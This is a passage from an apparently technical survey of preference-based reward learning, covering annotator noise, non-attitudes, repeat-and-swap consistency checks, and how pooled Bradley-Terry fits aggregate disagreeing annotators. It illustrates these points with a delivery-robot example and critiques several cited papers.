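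In most of the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels were only slightly less useful than perfect simulated ones. Depending on the task, a human label ranged from half as useful as a simulated label to equally useful. On the four-legged Ant robot, human labels did better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour an upright posture. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels.

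*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compares labels from people and from a program in more detail, using a simulated two-legged walker. Fifty people judged each pair of segments, and the majority answer became the label. The program always preferred the segment with the higher task reward. In the table, a score of 1 means performance equal to that of a policy trained directly on that reward.

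| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label from people and program, first round | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after the first round, human labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Score after the first round, program's labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average score after the last round, human labels | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Average score after the last round, program's labels | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

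Human labels produced better policies than the program's labels at first, when the walker's movements were mostly random. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties helped, since only people declared them. After the last round of labels, the policies trained on the program's labels were better, perhaps because people found it hard to rank movements that were all close to the goal.

Random errors can't easily explain why the labels so seldom matched the program's. If each of 50 people independently chose the program's winner 70% of the time, the majority would choose it more than 99% of the time. Some mismatches are ties, and the rest suggest that people were judging something other than the task reward. The policy that learned to "walk" from human labels ran instead. The scores measure the task reward, so they also favour the program, which labels by that reward.

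Agreement between people was a poor guide to how useful their labels were. Agreement was lowest in the first round, when human labels gave better results than the program's, and had risen considerably by the last round. In a separate test on first-round labels, training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement gave scores of 0.55, 0.56 and 1.08 on the three tasks, compared with 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for 100 random pairs. Training on the pairs with the least agreement gave the worst scores on all three tasks.

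### Answers without a preference

All these models assume that the annotator has a preference and sometimes reports it badly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some answers express no preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to Converse (1964), who found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording produces a different answer.

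Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from two datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people score chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions cover only answers that had changed, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

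The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose 150 prompts, many of them deliberately borderline, and asked 100 people to rate how harmful each one was from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and found that 17% of the time a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request to override a reactor's safety controls.

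They also report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13 points. Both figures seem to overstate the effect of filtering. According to the paper's appendix, 17 of 150 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% appears to combine both counts, but filtering accounts for only the 17, or 11%. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much. Some borderline verdicts would also change between two random groups of annotators, since the simulation used only five votes per prompt.

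The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme can therefore look less consistent than someone who rates them all 90. This could partly explain why the "inconsistent" half of raters gave lower harm ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence of a systematic bias.

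All of this evidence consists of ratings of text, and the study didn't test comparisons of trajectories. A person whose use of a 100-point scale drifts might still choose consistently between two responses. But the objection could also apply to trajectory comparisons, because an annotator who sees two nearly identical robot-arm clips and has no tie button must pick one, even without a preference.

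### Repeating pairs and swapping sides

Defenders of the standard approach can reply that a *random-utility model*, such as Bradley-Terry, is meant to describe varying answers. If someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and the model measures it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They object that the model treats answers the same way when people have no preference or are responding to something irrelevant, such as wording or display order.

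Annotators with no preference between two trajectories may choose at random or follow an irrelevant feature, and the second does more harm. If they choose at random, they behave like annotators who lapse on every such pair. Their answers pull the scores together but don't favour any kind of trajectory. If they instead tend to pick the brighter video, the learner will reward brightness, and more labels will make it more confident. Randomising which side each video appears on can turn a preference for one side into noise, but it can't do this for a feature of the video itself.

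Collectors can test for some of these problems by showing a pair twice, once with the sides unchanged and once with them swapped. The table shows how often each annotator would choose the same trajectory both times if they don't remember their first answer.

| Annotator | Sides unchanged | Sides swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preference, 10% lapse rate | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Prefers one trajectory 75% of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% |
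| No preference, chooses at random | 50% | 50% |
| No preference, always chooses the left | 100% | 0% |

The last annotator would score perfectly on a test that only repeats pairs with the sides unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues define a check for display order but don't report any results from it.

One recommended basic check is to repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats, the standard error of the agreement rate is up to 11 percentage points. Twenty repeats are enough to detect someone who answers at random on clear pairs, but not to distinguish a weak preference from none. Reliably distinguishing an agreement rate of 62.5% from one of 50% takes about 120 repeats, so collectors would have to pool repeats across annotators or pairs.

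Repeating a comparison or swapping the sides can't reveal an error that an annotator makes consistently. An annotator who wrongly believes that the customer doesn't mind trampled flowers will choose run A every time, whichever side of the screen it is on. Gold questions about flowers would expose the mistake if whoever wrote the answers knew what the customer wanted.

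## What does one model learn from annotators who disagree?

Annotators who answer carefully can still want different things. In the delivery example, run A goes through the flowers and has a return of 6 − *p*, where *p* is the flower-bed penalty. Run B goes around them and has a return of 4. Suppose the penalty is 1 for 70% of customers and 6 for the other 30%. The first group prefers A by 1, and the second prefers B by 4.

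A *heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model* gives each person *u* a separate reward function *r_u* and applies the logistic formula to each person in turn. If every label comes from a randomly chosen customer, the probability that A wins is

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(r_u(A) - r_u(B))\big] = 0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) \approx 0.52$$

A wins about 52% of comparisons, but B has a higher average return of 4, compared with 3.5 for A. If all customers were identical and preferred B by 0.5, A would win 38% of the time.

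Averaging the probabilities gives a different answer from averaging the returns because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large differences in return. The strength of the second group's preference therefore hardly affects the labels. Even if that group's penalty were 600, A would still win 51% of comparisons.

A learner that fits one reward function to unlimited labels on this pair puts A ahead by 0.07. It infers a flower-bed penalty of 1.93, although the annotators' average is 2.5. Going around the flowers takes two extra moves, which the learned reward penalizes slightly more than trampling them, so the robot tramples them on every delivery.

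### What the pooled fit tracks

With more than two alternatives, a model fitted to all annotators' pooled labels still ranks them by average win rate. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when annotators disagree, this is equivalent to a voting rule called *Borda count*. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the collector included, even with unlimited labels.

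*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C. Half the annotators give them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4, so B has the highest average reward. When A and B appear equally often, the pooled fit ranks B first if C makes up 2% of the data, but ranks A first if C makes up 4%.

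A pooled fit can also favour an option that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, one third of annotators give a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another third swap the rewards for long and short, and the rest give the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one, but the pooled fit ranks the medium summary first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others.

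Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same bias in terms of people. If differences in features follow a normal distribution, the pooled reward weights are proportional to a weighted average of individual ones, in which people whose answers are nearly certain count for less. Under this formula, the influence of people with extremely strong preferences levels off, because a person's weight in the average falls only in proportion to the strength of their preferences. Aouad and colleagues write that this influence vanishes, which their formula does not support.

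### Near-duplicates

If a response's share of the data can change the ranking, copies of that response can too. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding an alternative almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the rewards from a standard pooled fit, even when the win rates in the data are exactly right. If a single reward function were behind all the labels, copies would do little harm, because the same scores would still fit every pair. When people disagree, no scores fit every pair, and the copies change which pairs the fit matches best.

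Their remedy weights each alternative by the share of the space of possible alternatives that lies closer to it than to any other in the data. Suppose each alternative has two features, and the data contain points at three corners of a unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The points get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last point at (0.9, 1) gives the copy and the original a combined weight of 0.42, compared with 0.5 under equal weighting.

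In a test of both methods, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies of descriptions changed the topic that the pooled fit ranked highest from romance to art, while the weighted fit barely changed. Procaccia and colleagues built this case to illustrate the problem and don't claim to know how common it is. Trajectory pools seem vulnerable to the same problem, since one behaviour policy may produce dozens of nearly identical runs. But the weighted fit needs a measure of distance, and two robot runs can be close in position even when only one includes a collision that annotators care about.

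### Whether the average is the right target

So far B has counted as the better run because its average return is higher. Aouad and colleagues justify this standard with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Shirali and colleagues defend it on more technical grounds. Comparisons can't determine the constant term in each person's rewards, and some targets depend on that constant. For example, if a policy should help whoever is worst off, adding 10 to one person's rewards can change who that is. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem. Their result shows which targets the labels can support, but not which target is fair or what the weights should be.

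Averaging rewards also requires a common unit, which the labels don't determine. The second group of customers would give the same answers if their rewards were a quarter as large and their inverse temperature were 4 instead of 1. They would then prefer B by only 1, and the average would favour A by 0.4. The theoretical results below avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same inverse temperature. Counting votes needs no common unit and weights everyone equally, so some people would accept the 52% majority for A as the right answer.

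The two standards agree on every pair if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, because the majority then prefers the option with the higher average utility. The *sign estimator* of Aouad and colleagues relies on this. It chooses scores to predict the winner of as many comparisons as possible, rather than to match the win rates. In a test with simulated people modelled on real ones, it reduced disagreement between the learned ranking and the average from 12% to 8% of pairs. The method needs no information about who gave each label. It wouldn't help with the delivery customers, whose preferences are lopsided. Most of them prefer A, so the sign estimator picks A too.

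### One comparison per person

If each person answers only once, no method can reliably find the option with the highest average utility without an assumption such as symmetry. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* by constructing a population in which people split evenly on every pair of options.

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the inverse temperature β is 5. About 20% of people give one special option a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 80% give the special option 0 and all the others 0.1. The special option has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But the minority's strong preference for it exactly offsets the majority's weak preference against it, so it wins half of its comparisons. Each of the other options also wins half the time against any other, because everyone values them equally. The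 data would therefore look the same whichever option was special.

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves. With one comparison per person and many options, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. The policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, the Nash equilibrium described earlier, achieves this bound. The worst case for a pooled Bradley-Terry fit is worse than that, but at most the square of it.

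The gap widens when the learned policy has to stay close to a starting model, as is usual for language models. The worst case for the pooled fit can then grow exponentially with β, while the Nash policy keeps its guarantee. In the example behind this result, most comparisons involve a popular option *c* that the starting model almost never produces. Option *b* beats *c* slightly more often than option *a* does, because a tiny minority loves *b*, so the pooled fit ranks *b* above *a*. The policy has to stay close to the starting model, so it rarely produces *c* and chooses *b* over *a*, although *a* has a far higher average utility. These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how much average utility is lost in real datasets.

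With several comparisons per person, a method can look for patterns in each person's answers, but common voting rules still fail. Gölz and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any rule that rarely picks an option that loses a majority vote against every other option. In a slightly altered version of their population, that losing option has the highest average utility.

### Asking the same person again

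Asking the same annotators a question again shows whether a split vote comes from people who disagree with each other or from people who waver. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split could come from at least three populations: one in which everyone wavers, one with two firmly opposed camps, and one in which nobody has a preference but the interface forces a choice.

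Stable disagreement is proportional to how often two random people disagree minus how often one person contradicts an earlier answer. For runs A and B, two random customers disagree 50% of the time, and a single customer contradicts an earlier answer 29% of the time. If every customer had the same 52% chance of preferring A, both rates would be 50%. Detecting the third population requires giving customers a button to abstain.

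Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many repeats are enough to rank language models by average utility. Each *context* is one user with one task, and the user compares the same two models *d* times in it. If Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models, a *d* proportional to log(1/Δ) is necessary and sufficient.

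Let *p* be a person's probability of preferring A. With *d* answers per person, the data determine only the population averages of *p*, *p*², and so on up to *p^d*. Repeats are necessary because two populations can agree on all of these and still have opposite average preferences. Each extra repeat shrinks the largest undetectable difference by roughly a constant factor, which is where the logarithm comes from.

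The obvious method estimates each person's preference by maximum likelihood, within the range of possible values, and averages the results. It needs a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ². A person at the top of the range can be underestimated but never overestimated, and this bias shrinks only as 1/√*d*. One of their better methods replaces the estimate for a person who chose A in *W* of *d* comparisons with

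$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_W - H_{d-W}\big), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{k}$$

The average of this quantity matches the first *d* terms of an infinite series for the true preference, so its bias shrinks exponentially.

For the delivery customers, whose true average preference for A is −0.5, the formula gives these results. The last column shows how many customers it takes for the estimate to lie two standard errors below zero.

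| Repeats per customer | Expected estimate | Customers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | Never |
| 5 | −0.003 | About 1,000,000 |
| 10 | −0.13 | About 800 |

Five repeats are enough in principle to get the order right, but ten make it practical. Getting within 0.05 of the true average would take more than 60 repeats, because the second group almost never chooses A and the series converges slowly for them. In the log(1/Δ) result, this slow convergence appears only through a constant that depends on β.

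A randomised method needs only one or two comparisons from most people. It draws the number of comparisons for each person from a distribution in which large numbers are rare, and gives later comparisons extra weight to compensate. The average number per context stays constant as Δ, the gap between models, shrinks, although the maximum grows as log(1/Δ). In simulations with five models, the average ranged from 1 to 2.24. The number of contexts grows as 1/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving Δ requires about four times as many contexts.

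All these results assume that repeated answers are independent once the context is fixed. That seems doubtful when a person sees the same pair again, because they may remember their earlier choice, want to appear consistent, or overlook the same thing again. Gölz and colleagues instead allow a person's repeated answers to be perfectly correlated.

If the delivery customers always repeated their first answer, the formula above would give an average of 0.034 × *H_d*. This average would favour A however many repeats the collector bought, and the apparent preference would grow with each one. The test of Saravanan and colleagues makes the same assumption as the formula and would also fail, because customers who waver but remember their answers would look like two groups with firm, opposite preferences.

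Collectors can reduce the problem by spacing out the repeats and swapping sides. They can also generate new responses from the same two language models each time, or film new runs of the same two robot policies. Memory then matters less, but the answers also vary with the particular responses or runs, and the method would have to account for that variation.

Response times might replace repeated labels. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) reports that choices and response times together identify the average preference of anonymous annotators. The proof uses a *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence and answers when the evidence reaches a boundary. A fast answer suggests a strong preference. The model assumes that everyone has the same boundary and is therefore equally cautious. With trajectories, viewing time could also obscure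 the link between response time and strength of preference.

### Which options appeal to the same people

A developer may want to know more than average utility. For example, a delivery company that lets customers choose between two routes should offer routes that appeal to different people, which requires knowing how customers' utilities for different routes correlate.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that pairwise win rates can't reveal how people's utilities for different options are correlated. They assume that a random person's utilities for the options follow a joint normal distribution. In the simplest case, where every option has the same average utility, people split evenly on each pair whatever the correlations.

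Asking people for the best of three options does reveal the correlations. Suppose three routes have equal average utility, and routes 2 and 3 are so similar that anyone who likes one likes the other. Route 1 is then the best of the three for about half of people, and routes 2 and 3 for about a quarter each. If the three utilities were independent, each route would be best for a third. (Splitting the best-of-three answers into pairs would be misleading here. Route 1 would beat route 2 at odds of 2 to 1, although people who see only those two are evenly split.)

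Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three answers determine all the averages and correlations, up to an arbitrary shift and scale. The number of answers needed grows with the square of the number of options. Their upper bound on this number also depends heavily on γ, the probability of the rarest ordering of any three options. Halving γ raises the bound by a factor of about 17 million, so the bound isn't useful for deciding how many answers to collect in practice.

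The test was to predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. On synthetic data with strong correlations and equal averages, a model fitted to pairs was right about 50% of the time, and one fitted to best-of-three answers was right 79% of the time. A method that tracked which user gave which ratings reached 78%, so several labels from one identifiable person can also reveal correlations.

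The gains were small on real data. On one set of sushi rankings, the model with correlations had an accuracy of 68%, compared with 66% for a standard model without them. For jokes and films the two were about equal. But the models produced different two-item sushi menus. The standard model's menu had two kinds of tuna, while the model with correlations replaced one with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who care less for tuna.

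### Modelling the differences

The main modelling options need increasingly detailed records.

| Approach | Data needed |
|---|---|
| One pooled reward function | Labels only |
| A slope and offset for each annotator | Annotator identifiers and several scores from each |
| Latent groups | Several labels from each annotator, grouped by annotator |
| A shared component plus individual ones | The same, from annotators with varied goals |

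**Annotator parameters with shrinkage.** Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts a shared reward model to each annotator's use of a rating scale. If the model gives a response a reward of *r*, the predicted score from annotator *j* is α_*j* *r* + β_*j*, where α_*j* is a slope and β_*j* an offset. A few scores give only a rough estimate of each, so the method pulls every annotator's estimate towards the population mean. The annotator's own estimate gets the weight

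$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where τ² is the variance of the parameter across annotators and *V_j* is the sampling variance of the estimate for annotator *j*. If the two are equal, the result lies halfway between the annotator's own estimate and the mean.

Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot responses, using 1,394 people with at least six scores each. The typical error on new scores was 25.5 points out of 100 with one slope and offset for everyone, 23.7 with separate estimates for each person, and 23.3 with shrinkage, which is 8.58% lower than with the shared slope and offset. Accuracy at predicting which of two responses a person preferred didn't change, because a line with a positive slope never reverses an order. The method can correct for strict and lenient scorers, but it can't represent people who disagree about whether A is better than B. In a comparison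 the offset cancels, leaving only the slope, which acts like an inverse temperature.

Demographic data couldn't replace the identifiers. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically clear effect on the fitted parameters, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

**Latent groups.** If people fall into a few types, with similar rewards within each type, a learner can try to infer each person's type from their labels. Shirali and colleagues study how such information helps methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a reward model. They find that a second label from the same person is enough for an approximate correction towards average utility. If every pair has a label from every type, an exact method exists, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

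The arithmetic for two equally large types shows how discarding labels can help. If one type prefers A by 1 and the other prefers B by 4, the odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B are

$$\frac{\sigma(1)\,\sigma(-4)}{\sigma(-1)\,\sigma(4)} = e^{1-4} = e^{-3}$$

A model fitted to the unanimous pairs therefore learns a difference of −3, the sum of the two preferences, or twice their average. Keeping only unanimous pairs exaggerates every difference when annotators share one reward function, but here it adds up different people's preferences correctly. However, it discards every pair on which the annotators disagree. These two types agree on only 28% of such comparisons, and ten types with no preference would agree on 0.2%. Shirali and colleagues prove that no exact method of this direct kind can use the discarded pairs, so they recommend separate reward models for developers with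 the resources for them.

**A shared component.** People with different goals may still agree on what to avoid. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study preferences between pairs of trajectory segments in which the reward at each step is

$$r(s, a, z) = r_{\text{user}}(s, a, z) + r_{\text{share}}(s, a)$$

where *z* stands for the unobserved goals of the user. The shared part is a large penalty for unsafe actions and 0 otherwise. They prove that if the penalty is large enough for every user to prefer any safe trajectory to any unsafe one, a pooled reward function learns to do so too. But it also learns the users' goals, and if one group supplies a large enough share of the labels, it ranks all trajectories exactly as that group does. Adding such a reward to a new task can push the agent towards the majority's old goals.

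This method reuses behaviour instead of rewards. A neural network converts one user's labels into a short list of numbers that represents the user's goals. The learner trains a policy to act well for any such list, which gives it a range of skills. For a new task, a second policy, trained only on that task's reward, chooses which skill to use at each moment. If every skill is safe, a combination of them should also be safe.

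Lin and Brown tested this in six simulated environments in which agents had to reach targets or move at certain speeds without entering forbidden areas or breaking speed limits. Programs supplied the labels. The table shows average results when the learner had only recorded data. A reward of 1 equals the reward of a method that knows the true safety rule, and a violation score of 1 equals the score of an agent that ignores safety.

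| Method | Task reward | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus pooled reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combined skills, labels based on return | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Combined skills, labels based on regret | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The pooled reward did better in two of the six environments, where it earned more task reward and caused no violations. It did worst with the simulated runner HalfCheetah, where its task reward was 0.44, compared with over 0.9 for combined skills. When one group supplied ten times as many labels as the others, the average scores for combined skills changed by less than 0.02, while results for the pooled reward worsened by at least 0.1. Randomly flipping labels left the task reward of combined skills mostly unchanged but increased violations.

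The method depends on a safety rule that everyone shares, and the experiments were designed to include one. The delivery customers share no such rule about flowers. The skills learned from the 70% of customers with a low penalty would include driving through the flower bed, and a robot given a new task that rewards only speed could use those skills at any customer's house.
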